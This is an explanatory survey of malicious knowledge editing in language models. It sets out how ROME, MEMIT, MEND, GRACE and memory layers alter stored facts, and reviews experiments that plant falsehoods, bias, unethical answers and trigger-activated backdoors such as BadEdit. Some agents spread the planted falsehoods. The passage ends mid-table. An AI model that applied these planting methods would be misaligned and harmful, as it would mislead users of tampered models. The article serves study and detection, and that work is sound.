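# Malicious knowledge edits in language models: planting false facts and backdoors, and detecting them

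## How knowledge edits, backdoors and memory slots work

Knowledge editing makes a small, targeted change to a trained language model to alter its answer about a chosen subject without retraining. It began as a maintenance technique. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson when asked who is British prime minister. Retraining a model to correct one name makes little sense given the cost, which *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts at over $2.4 million for Meta's LLaMA.

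The new answer in a knowledge edit does not have to be true. A malicious edit is a knowledge edit made to plant a falsehood, a bias, a harmful behaviour or a backdoor (a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who invented one of the best-known editing methods, warned in the ethics note of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that people could use direct editing to add "malicious misinformation, bias, or other adversarial data".

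How hard an edit is to find depends a lot on where it is stored. Most editors change the model's existing parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set by training, which also store everything else the model has learned. Other designs keep edits in separate memory slots, which have addresses and can be counted.

### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Layer by layer it adds to these vectors. The attention part of a layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward part then works on each token's vector alone. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value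 Memories*, proposed to read them as a memory. The layer consists of two matrices, K and V, and computes

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

Each row of K is a key, and each row of V is the matching value. The layer scores the token's vector x against every key, and the function f sets negative scores to zero. The output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by its key's score. Each key therefore detects some pattern in the text, and its value is what the layer adds when that pattern appears.

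To test this, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, drew 160 keys at random and collected the 25 training passages that gave each key its highest scores. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by each key's passages, and found at least one for every key and 3.6 on average. One key in layer 13 responded to text ending in a time range, and one in layer 16 to text about television programmes. In the upper layers, the word that a value promotes most was also the next word in its key's top passage in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

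The same experiments are evidence against looking for one fact in one row. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 rows, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction for the next word differs from the top prediction of every individual value. Later interpretability work, such as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), still starts from the key-value interpretation and treats the output as a blend of values.

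### One fact on its way through the model

A GPT model reliably completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". To find which internal vectors carry that answer, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 such facts. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single internal vector to its value from the normal run. If the right answer comes back, that vector carried the fact.

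The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward contribution accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6.

From this they inferred how the model recalls a fact. Early attention layers gather "Space" and "Needle" into the vector of the name's last token. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model read that vector as a key and add what the model associates with the subject, including its city. Attention in later layers copies the information to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next word. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) cites work by Hase and others suggesting that this account of recall may be a poor guide to where an edit works best.

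### ROME and its rank-one update

Meng and colleagues turned the path into an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME. It treats the second matrix of a single middle feed-forward layer, here called W, as one linear memory: multiply W by the key for a subject, and out comes what the layer has to add about that subject. (This differs from the row-by-row view of Geva and colleagues, since a key is now a whole pattern of activity across the rows.) To change one fact, ROME replaces W by

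W′ = W + u vᵀ

with v = C⁻¹k and u = (t − Wk) / (vᵀk). The vector k is the key for the subject, which ROME obtains by running the model on short texts that end in the subject's name and averaging. The vector t is the output the editor would like the layer to give. ROME finds it by a numerical search for an output that makes the model state the new fact, with a penalty for changing what the model takes the subject to be. C summarises the keys that the layer meets in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia.

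The dot product of v with a key is a single number that sets how strongly the edit applies to that key. The layer adds u, scaled by that number, to its original output. Because u includes a division by vᵀk, the new output for the edited subject is exactly t.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows this. The first output coordinate pushes the model towards "Seattle" and the second towards "Paris". The layer stores three Seattle sights: the Space Needle with key (1, 0), Pike Place Market with key (0, 1) and the Seattle Monorail with key (1, 1). W has the rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), so all three keys push towards Seattle. An editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris, so the output for its key must change from (2, 0) to t = (0, 2).

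- C is the sum of k kᵀ over the three keys and has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying its inverse by the Space Needle's key gives v = (2/3, −1/3).
- The error to correct is t − Wk = (−2, 2), and vᵀk = 2/3, so u = (−3, 3).
- The product u vᵀ has the rows (−2, 1) and (2, −1), and W′ has the rows (0, 3) and (2, −1).

| Subject | Key | Product with v | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
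| Space Needle | (1, 0) | 2/3 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Pike Place Market | (0, 1) | −1/3 | (2, 0) | (3, −1) |
| Seattle Monorail | (1, 1) | 1/3 | (4, 0) | (3, 1) |

The Space Needle now yields Paris, and the other two have shifted a little but still yield Seattle. The correction by C⁻¹ lets ROME avoid a large change to any one of the other facts by allowing small changes across them. With the plain key in place of v, Pike Place Market would not have moved at all, but the Monorail would have landed on (2, 2), a tie between the two cities.

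The change to W is called "rank-one" because two vectors determine all of it, however large W is. Every row of the change is therefore a multiple of vᵀ. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify edited layers.

The standard test of such a method measures how well it plants falsehoods. Meng and colleagues built a dataset for this, CounterFact, with 21,919 records containing false statements that a model initially finds unlikely. They tested ROME on GPT-2 XL across 7,500 records. After each edit, the model rated the false answer above the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the question. They also measured locality, the share of answers on unrelated subjects that an edit leaves unchanged, using a strict test that asks about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is still right. The model preferred the right answer there in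 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new statement) also scored 100% on the edited facts, but only 40.4% on the neighbours.

The choice of neighbours matters because nearly every method Meng and colleagues tried looked harmless on randomly chosen unrelated questions. Locality figures for different editors are therefore comparable only when they were measured on the same kind of unrelated questions.

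One ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The edited model then generated text saying he had invented the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit, but its text about another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed within the physical sciences. ROME changes one fact at a time, and a statement and its reverse need separate edits. For example, editing "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

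### Many edits at once: MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts under the name MEMIT. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) states the difference compactly: ROME forces the layer to give the new output exactly, while MEMIT asks for the best overall fit, in the sense of least squares, to the new facts and the old ones together. The change to a layer becomes

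Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts, the columns of R are the errors that the present matrix makes on them, and C₀ stands for the keys of existing knowledge. The larger C₀, the more the old knowledge resists.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8, based on the tracing experiments. For each fact, MEMIT first finds a vector for the subject's last token after layer 8 that would make the model state the new fact. It then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after editing each layer, because the edit changes the input to the next one.

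In a test with 10,000 true facts on GPT-J, the model gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases after MEMIT. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, reached only 21.0% and badly damaged the model, whose accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%, compared with 26.6% after MEMIT. For someone searching the weights, MEMIT's change is less simple than ROME's because its rank in each layer can be as high as the number of facts in the batch, and it alters six matrices instead of one.

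Two other editors train a second, smaller network to predict the weight change, without first locating the fact in the model. MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, starts from the gradient, which determines the direction in which fine-tuning on the new answer would move each weight. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a product of two vectors, the layer's input and an error signal at its output. MEND's editor network takes these two vectors and returns two better ones. MEND then scales their product by a learned step size and subtracts it from the weights. This factoring makes the method practical, because a plain linear map from a full gradient to a rank-one update would need 2d³ parameters for a matrix of side d, or two trillion at d = 10,000.

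MEND's editor learns from a collection of practice edits. Training penalises the editor when the edited model fails to give the new answer to a rephrased question, or when the model's predictions on a random other question change. The editor therefore learns locality from examples, whereas in ROME and MEMIT locality comes from the statistics in C.

MEND adds up the changes it predicts for different facts, and with many facts these can cancel each other. MALMEN, the method of Tan and colleagues, keeps the editor network and replaces the sum. It reads each predicted change as a request, "for this key, shift the output by this much", and then solves for the single matrix that best meets all the requests:

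S = D Uᵀ (U Uᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here U holds the keys and D holds the requested shifts. The formula has the same form as MEMIT's, except that a trained network produces the shifts and a constant λ replaces MEMIT's statistics of old knowledge. Tan and colleagues report that the method edits hundreds of times more facts than MEND does with the same editor architecture.

### Codebooks: a key, a value and a radius

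GRACE, a method by Hartvigsen and colleagues, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a lookup table, or codebook, to one layer. The codebook starts empty. Each entry consists of a key (the internal vector that the model produced on the input that needed correcting), a value (a replacement for the layer's output) and a radius. For each new input, GRACE measures the distance from the input's vector to the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer runs as usual. For example, with a radius of 1, a paraphrase at distance 0.6 would get the edited answer, and a different question at distance 1.4 would get the model's original answer.

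If an edit is far from all existing keys, GRACE adds a new entry to the table. If it is near a key with the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius. If the nearby key has a different answer, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

Because of the widening rule, the number of entries is only a lower bound on the number of edits. In a question-answering test, Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 edits that produced 137 entries, about seven edits per entry. When they corrected invented sentences in biographies, where every correction is different, 1,392 edits produced 1,341 entries. They list as an advantage of the method that users can explicitly monitor the influence of new edits. However, a monitor would see vectors and distances, and would need to do further work to learn which question an entry answers and how.

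Some designs are harder to classify. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) adds a matrix, initially all zeros, beside one of the model's own. Each edit changes only a subset of the new matrix's columns, and a database stores a mask recording which ones. For a new question, the model computes a mask, finds the closest stored one and uses the extra matrix only if the two overlap enough. Wang and colleagues tested this with up to 15,000 edits. One can count the masks, but different edits may change the same columns, so a column does not belong to any single edit.

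### Memory layers and their slots

A memory layer adds a large table of learned parameters to the model. Each row of the table is a memory slot, which holds a key and a value. The layer turns the token's vector into a query, finds the k slots whose keys match it best, and returns the average of their values, weighted by how well each key matches. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) described a version in which each training input updates only a few slots. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced one or more feed-forward layers with memory layers and scaled the design up to 128 billion memory parameters.

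Comparing a query with a million keys would be slow, so each key combines two halves, one from each of two short lists. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys yield about a million combinations, but the layer scores only 2,048 half-keys. Berges and colleagues found that memory slots helped most on factual questions, where a small model with 64 million slots performed nearly as well as a model trained with ten times the computing power.

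A memory layer is read very sparsely compared with a feed-forward layer, where hundreds of rows fire on every token. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to teach a trained model new facts by updating a few selected memory slots. In its set-up, each token uses 32,768 parameters of the memory layer, compared with 50 million in the feed-forward layer that the memory layer replaces.

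Fusion parameters are the weights that transform what the model reads from a memory table and control how much of it enters the model. The backbone is everything outside the memory module. DeepSeek's Engram computes which rows to read directly from the last few tokens of the text instead of searching for matching keys, as *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes.

Malicious edits can be harder to find in a memory table than in a GRACE codebook. The codebook is empty until somebody edits the model, so every entry in it comes from an edit. The slots of a memory layer already hold what the model learned in pretraining, its main training run, so a malicious edit there would be a few altered rows among millions of legitimate ones. Without a clean copy (a trusted, unmodified version of the same model) for comparison, the altered rows may not look unusual.

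### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

Anyone who asks about the Space Needle can see a falsehood planted about it, but a backdoor appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, phrase or context chosen by the attacker. In key-value terms, the key represents the trigger and the value represents the behaviour. Planting a backdoor is similar enough to planting a false fact that the BadEdit attack treats it as a knowledge-editing problem, as *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) notes.

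Two rates describe a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Fogel and colleagues measure both on matched pairs, the same input with and without the trigger, so only the trigger can explain a difference. If 450 of 500 inputs produce the behaviour with the trigger and 2 of the same 500 produce it without, the attack success rate is 90% and the false activation rate is 0.4%.

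The figures depend on what counts as success. An attack meant to make a model comply with harmful requests may stop it from refusing without making it produce anything usable, so Fogel and colleagues record the loss of refusals separately from harmful completions.

False activations and poor locality can both expose an attacker's edit. At a false activation rate of 0.1%, a service that answers a million ordinary questions a day would show the planted behaviour a thousand times a day. A precise key and little disturbance elsewhere make an editor good at honest corrections, and they also make a malicious edit harder to notice.

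### How an attacker gets in

In the usual threat model, the attacker downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can obtain), alters a small part of it and publishes the result for others to use. *Has this Fact been Edited?* points out that any user can upload a model to the Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for sharing models, with one line of code and no validation or testing. The victims choose the altered version because it is convenient or because its page promises some improvement. The defender examines the finished model once and may be able to get the original for comparison.

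The other threat model concerns a model that its operator keeps updating after release, where the attacker can write to the updates or to the table that stores them. Researchers have studied such attacks less, but the components of such a system already exist. GRACE is designed to take in a stream of corrections while the model is in service. Engram's tables can be kept in cheaper storage apart from the backbone, and Fogel and colleagues observe that if a developer distributes the memory separately, someone could replace it without touching the backbone's files. A clean copy of the model helps the defender less here, because honest updates also make the model differ from that copy. The defender has to distinguish malicious changes from wanted ones after every update.

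Experiments have yet to settle whether storing edits in a countable set of places, such as a codebook or a memory layer, does more to help someone find a malicious edit or hide one. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves GRACE and similar methods out of its detection experiments because a user can undo their edits by removing the added module. That works if the user knows the module is there and wants nothing in it. An operator whose codebook holds a thousand useful corrections and one planted lie can't delete it without losing the corrections, and a memory layer can't be removed this way because it is part of the model. Countable storage may also help an attacker, because a codebook entry with a small radius has no effect on nearly all the questions a tester might think of, and a check that covers only the backbone will show no changed parameters.

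## Experiments that plant false facts, bias and harmful answers by editing

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, ran the first systematic test of knowledge editing as an attack. They planted false and prejudiced statements in five open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama3-8b, two versions of Mistral-7b, Alpaca-7b and Vicuna-7b. On each model they compared ROME with fine-tuning of a single layer and with in-context editing, which only adds the statement to the prompt. In-context editing leaves the model unchanged, so an attacker could not use it to publish an altered model, but its scores still measure how readily a model repeats a falsehood in its prompt.

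### Everyday and obscure falsehoods

The test set had 100 falsehoods that contradict common sense, such as "vaccines contain microchips", and 100 built on rare terms from five sciences, such as "osteoblasts impede myelination" (osteoblasts are cells that build bone, and myelination is the coating of nerve fibres). Each falsehood came with a direct question ("What do vaccines contain?"), a rewording of it, and a version that used another name for the subject ("immunizations"). GPT-4 judged whether the answers matched the planted falsehood.

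Before editing, Llama3-8b gave the false answer to at most 10% of the questions of any kind. Afterwards it gave the planted answer in these shares of cases:

| Method | Everyday: direct | Everyday: reworded | Everyday: other name | Obscure: direct | Obscure: reworded | Obscure: other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90% | 70% | 72% | 52% | 47% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning | 88% | 72% | 86% | 67% | 62% | 62% |
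| In-context | 76% | 65% | 66% | 60% | 61% | 33% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that everyday falsehoods are easier to plant than obscure ones. Results from the other four models support this mainly for questions that use another name for the subject, where the edited models repeated everyday falsehoods more often in all 15 combinations of model and method. On the direct question, they repeated obscure falsehoods more often in 6 of the 15. With ROME, for example, Vicuna-7b repeated 80% of the obscure falsehoods and 75% of the everyday ones. A likely reason is that an edit about osteoblasts affects a question about "bone-forming cells" only if the model connects the two names. An attacker whose victims use the technical term would lose little by choosing an obscure subject.

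The same method also worked much better on some models than on others. Fine-tuning planted 88% of the everyday falsehoods in Llama3-8b but only 35% in the newer Mistral.

### One biased sentence and unrelated answers

To plant bias, Chen and colleagues asked questions about short scenes that don't contain the answer. In one, a girl and a boy join a maths class, and the question asks for the gender of the poor performer. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and the planted answer is "female". After ROME edits, Llama3-8b gave the stereotyped answer in 92% of the gender cases, up from 44%, and in all of the race cases, up from 15%. There were only 25 statements about gender and 27 about race, so one statement changes the rate by about four percentage points.

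They then planted one stereotyped sentence at a time and asked the model about other things, such as the gender of a secretary in a scene with a man and a woman. Planting a single sentence about gender with ROME raised Llama3-8b's bias score on questions about gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. Fine-tuning also raised the scores, while in-context editing had much less effect. The effect depended heavily on which sentence was planted. Across the five gender sentences they tried, the standard deviation of the bias score on race questions was 11.6 points with ROME and 21.8 with fine-tuning.

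The bias score counts every answer except "unknown" as biased, whichever group the model names. Since the planted sentences train the model to name a group where "unknown" is right, the edited model may have become more prejudiced, or it may just have become less likely to answer "unknown". Chen and colleagues compared the edited model only with the unedited one. A control model with a harmless edit of the same size would have helped to separate the two explanations.

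Hazra and colleagues used ROME to plant an unethical response, and the edited models then gave more unethical responses on both the same topic and different ones, as Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Position*. Earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the training data are harmless, so some of this effect may come from changing the weights at all, regardless of the edit's content. Like poor locality, effects on other topics make an attack easier to notice.

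### EditRisk-Bench and its five editors

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines several existing datasets into a larger test with three categories of risk. Misinformation makes up 5,936 of the 6,863 items, including 3,000 multi-step questions on false facts and 1,868 on facts that have changed in the real world. Another 127 items, taken from Chen and colleagues, test for bias, and 800 on safety violations test whether an edit leads to unethical or unsafe answers. The tables of attack success cover misinformation, and for the other two categories Mao and colleagues report only that the trend is the same.

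They edited GPT2-XL, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods. ROME, MEMIT and Knowledge Neurons change weights, and Knowledge Neurons looks for the individual units assumed to hold a fact. IKE is a form of in-context editing. Mao and colleagues also class WISE as in-context editing, but Youssef and colleagues group it with GRACE as a memory-based editor. WISE stores new facts in an added memory, which the model uses for related questions.

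The multi-step questions test whether a planted fact carries through a chain of reasoning. For example, if an edit has moved the Space Needle to Paris, a consistent model asked who is mayor of the city where the Space Needle stands would name the mayor of Paris. These are the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct:

| Editor | Gives the planted answer (22% before editing) | Locality | Multi-step answers that follow the edit, before and after |
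|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Neurons | 21.1% | 95.8% | 15.9% → 16.8% |
| ROME | 99.1% | 41.7% | 15.6% → 21.0% |
| MEMIT | 72.1% | 36.8% | 15.0% → 16.1% |
| IKE | 60.3% | 64.1% | 13.8% → 30.1% |
| WISE | 100% | 100% | 13.3% → 47.9% |

Knowledge Neurons had high locality only because it changed almost nothing, including the answer it was supposed to change. The 22% success rate before editing is high for false answers, since Llama3-8b produced only 1% of the everyday falsehoods before editing in Chen and colleagues' test. Partial credit for answers that overlap with the planted one may explain the difference, so the two sets of success rates are hard to compare directly.

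In the multi-step test, ROME made the model repeat 100% of the planted facts when asked about them one at a time. The model answered 59% of the single steps in the chains as the edits required, but only 21% of the final questions. MEMIT gained one point, which is less than the starting figures differ from each other, even though they all describe the same unedited model. WISE did best on Llama3-8B, but on Mistral-7B it raised the score only from 22.3% to 25.7%. A falsehood planted in the weights therefore mostly doesn't carry over to questions that depend on it. The model may say that the Space Needle is in Paris and still name the mayor of Seattle when asked who is mayor of the city where it stands, and a user who asks such a follow-up question could notice the contradiction.

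Edits reflecting real changes carried over to multi-step answers more often than edits planting invented facts. With ROME on Llama3-8B, 45.6% of multi-step answers followed the real changes. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to plausibility, arguing that a believable update is easier to edit into a model than an invented fact. But the questions on real changes were also shorter, with about 76% needing only two steps, compared with 38% of those on invented facts.

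Larger models received only in-context edits. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 repeated between 87% and 95% of the planted facts. Their multi-step answers followed the edits in 27% to 29% of cases with IKE, and in 63% to 70% with PokeMQA, a method designed for multi-step questions. On DeepSeek-R1, the PokeMQA rate fell from 70% with one edited case to 46% with all 3,000. Mao and colleagues conclude that advanced models can be highly vulnerable, but their experiments measured how well these models follow statements in their context. An honest operator supplying a correction wants the same behavior, and an attacker would need control of that context.

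### Low locality beside steady benchmarks

After ROME edits, Llama3-8B-Instruct almost always gives the planted answer, and its scores on general tests barely change. Mao and colleagues tested the model on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), NaturalQuestions (factual questions), GSM8K (school maths) and NLI (whether one sentence follows from another). Edits that planted false facts lowered these scores by at most 1.3 points, on NLI. However, the model kept only 42% of its answers on the questions that measure locality.

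Both results can be true because the tests use different questions. Very few questions in a general benchmark are close to the edited subject. If one question in 1,000 were close to it and the edit changed 58% of those answers, the edit would change about 0.06% of all answers, far below the variation of about one point that Mao and colleagues measured on BoolQ and NLI. Locality questions can be much closer to the edit. The single-step misinformation items come from RippleEdits, a dataset built to study how edits affect surrounding facts. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) also found that edits can spread too far, altering related facts and contradicting other knowledge.

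Benchmark scores also differ from locality because they count right answers rather than unchanged ones. Llama3-8B gets only 33% of NaturalQuestions right, so an edit could replace many wrong answers with other wrong answers without changing the score. The score would also stay the same if the edited model gained as many right answers as it lost.

The benchmark evidence is also weaker than it looks. The bias-edit rows in Mao and colleagues' EditRisk-Bench match those of Chen and colleagues to the second decimal, so they are not an independent check. ROME bias edits changed the NaturalQuestions score by 0.07 points from the original pre-edit score of 35.81%, though the EditRisk-Bench table seems to show an improvement of almost three points. The GSM8K scores are suspiciously high, at 99.6% for Llama3-8B and 92.3% even for the older Llama2-7B. If the marking was lenient or the questions were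 easy, the test could miss a small loss of ability.

Mao and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, conclude that malicious edits are hard to detect, which is true if one runs only general benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also found that honest corrections left the scores about where malicious edits did, so these benchmarks can't distinguish the two. Youssef and colleagues extend the claim to unrelated facts, because most editing methods score well on leaving them unchanged. The claim doesn't hold for ROME, whose score on this measure, called locality, was 42% on Llama3-8B and no higher than 50% on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. ROME did much better on GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues measured only a small loss on neighbouring subjects, but they used different questions and an older model.

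Someone who has a clean copy of the model and suspects a particular subject could exploit this by comparing the two models' answers to nearby questions. If each nearby answer has a 42% chance of staying the same, independently of the others, the chance that five all stay the same is 1.3%. This doesn't help a tester who doesn't know which subject to check, and a changed answer does not show whether the edit was malicious. In Mao and colleagues' preliminary tests, a classifier also recognised ROME and MEMIT edits, but it did not generalise well to editing methods it had not seen.

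WISE is more relevant to the question of separate storage because it keeps edits in added memory, outside the model's original weights. It planted the falsehoods on Llama3-8B with 100% success and left 100% of the locality answers unchanged, as expected if the added memory doesn't affect unrelated questions. Comparing nearby answers with those of a clean copy would then find nothing, as long as the questions fall outside the range of the stored edits. Someone inspecting the model's files could still find the added memory.

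### From one edited model to others

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a falsehood planted in one language model agent spreads to other agents that read its messages. Five agents with different personalities discussed a fact for three rounds in a shared chat. The attacker had used ROME to plant the falsehood in one agent and extra training to make that agent support its claims with evidence, but could not control any agent's prompt. The experiments used Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, with 1,000 facts from each of two datasets.

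Models accept a falsehood more readily when it comes with evidence. Vicuna gave the false answer to 1.5% of the questions on the CounterFact facts when the prompt added no context, 47.7% when the prompt stated the false answer, and 87.1% when the prompt also included evidence that Vicuna itself had invented. Evidence written by GPT-4, a much stronger model, raised the rate only slightly further, to 95.3%.

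After the chat, the unedited agents gave the planted CounterFact answer in 42% of cases for Vicuna, 38% for Llama 3 and 51% for Gemma. Without the extra training, the figures were 23%, 36% and 47%, so the training made a large difference on these facts only for Vicuna. More rounds of conversation increased the spread. Falsehoods written to be offensive spread less, reaching 15% to 18% on the same dataset, which Ju and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training.

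The unedited agents may also have corrected some of the edited agent's false answers. An edited Vicuna agent gave the planted answer 98.6% of the time on its own, but only 62.7% of the time after the group chat.

Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, stayed within 0.1 points of its original 66.6%. Gemma's score didn't change either, but it was only 13.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions, so we can learn little from it about whether the attack did any damage. Unlike EditRisk-Bench, Ju and colleagues measured locality by comparing the answers with the truth, and even unedited agents scored only 32% to 42% on CounterFact.

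The falsehoods can outlast the conversation. Some agents save their chats and search them to answer later questions, and Ju and colleagues found that saved chats could keep influencing unedited agents. Restoring the edited model would not remove the falsehoods from these chats, so a defender would have to find them there as well as in the model's weights.

A second experiment by the same group had a very different outcome. In *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a programming team of one manager, three coders and an agent that ran the code. They planted a false fact relevant to the task in one coder, for example that the Python function for removing duplicates from a list is "distinct()" rather than "set()". A ROME edit lowered the share of tasks the team solved from 30.7% to 29.9% with Llama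 3.1 8B, and from 71.5% to 71.0% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

The teams often found another way to do the job. Ju and colleagues found that Qwen's code avoided the function targeted by the edit 61.6% of the time before ROME edits and 64.8% after. But when ROME planted ten false beliefs per task, the Llama team produced a code file in only 62% of its attempts, compared with 99% with one false belief. The share of tasks it solved hardly fell, from 29.9% to 28.4%.

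Ju and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier attacks partly to the task, since a factual question usually has one right answer but many different programs can solve the same problem. They also note that earlier attackers used prompts or extra training to make the manipulated agent hold on to its belief, whereas their own attack changed only the coder's knowledge. Together, the evidence suggests that an edited falsehood spreads best when the group has to agree on a single fact and one member argues for it.

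Groups of agents can mislead stronger models too. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tested 13 unedited models, and GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6% to 41.6% under one form of group interaction. This suggests that the second half of the attack, the spread from agent to agent, can work on much more capable models. It does not show that an attacker could plant the falsehood in such a model by editing.

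### Known questions and small models

In all the editing experiments here, the test question comes from the same record as the edit. For example, the researchers plant an answer about vaccines and then ask about vaccines. A real attacker doesn't know how users will phrase their questions or what else they will mention. Chen and colleagues also instructed the models to reply with a short phrase or a single word, which leaves no room for a model to qualify the planted answer or contradict it in the next sentence.

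Context can completely cancel the effect of an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives the example of a model edited to name a new US president, which returns to its original answer when the prompt also contains the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The success rates above therefore probably overstate how often users would see the planted answer. Such prompts could also help defenders by revealing that the model once gave a different answer.

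The models whose weights researchers edited were small. Chen and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work and planned to test a 70-billion-parameter model next. Mao and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1 only through its context, although its weights are public, so an attacker could edit them. Their tests gave the models no access to outside sources, so they don't measure what happens when an edited model can look up the fact.

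## Experiments that plant backdoors in ordinary weights

Unlike an edited fact, a backdoor edit must make the trigger work in any surrounding text and leave the model's answer to the same text unchanged when the trigger is absent. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built the first such edit in *BadEdit*, and later editing attacks use their method as a baseline.

### Why one key is not enough

ROME can change the location a model gives for the Space Needle using a single key because the vector at the end of the name stays much the same from sentence to sentence. A trigger has no such stable key because attention adds information from the preceding words to its vector, so the same trigger produces different keys in a film review and a news story.

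An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a key has three coordinates. The first is 1 when a review praises the acting, the second is 1 when it praises the plot, and the third is 1 when the trigger is present. An attacker edits the layer using only a review that praises the acting and contains the trigger, so the edited key is (1, 0, 1). In the simplest version of ROME, which uses the plain key k in place of C⁻¹k, the strength of the edit on any other input is the dot product of that input's key with the edited key, divided by the edited key's dot product with itself, which is 2.

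| Input | Key | Strength after editing with one key | Strength after editing with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting review with trigger | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Plot review with trigger | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Acting review, no trigger | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plot review, no trigger | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The one-key edit works at half strength both on a new review with the trigger and on the old review without it, because a single example cannot separate the trigger from the text around it. If the attacker also requires full strength on the second triggered review and none on the two clean ones, the edit can depend only on the third coordinate. Real layers have thousands of coordinates and none reserved for the trigger, so the attacker has to use examples to find a direction that isolates the trigger.

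BadEdit plants a backdoor by adding together two weight changes of the kind MEMIT makes. It computes one from texts that contain the trigger, paired with the attacker's answer, and the other from the same texts without the trigger, paired with the right answers.

BadEdit's change to the weights leaves a trace because, as with MEMIT, the number of keys limits its rank. BadEdit uses 15 texts in two versions each, so its change to any one matrix has a rank of at most 30, while an arbitrary change to the same matrix in GPT-2 XL could have a rank of 1,600. The change is less regular than ROME's, which has rank one, but someone who subtracted a clean copy from the edited model would still see a difference of unusually low rank. If the victim had fine-tuned the model after the edit, the difference would include those changes too.

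### BadEdit compared with fine-tuning

Li and colleagues attacked GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on four tasks. With the trigger present, the model was to call any film review negative, file any news story under sport, name Hungarian as anyone's mother tongue, or give a negative opinion on any topic. The usual way to plant such behaviour is to fine-tune the whole model on examples, some of which contain the trigger and the wrong label. On GPT-2 XL, with film reviews as the target, the two approaches compared as follows:

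| Method | Examples | Time | Attack success rate | Loss on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67,349 | 2.2 hours | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 1,500 | 0.5 hours | 97.4% | 26.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 150 | 0.2 hours | 89.5% | 27.1% |
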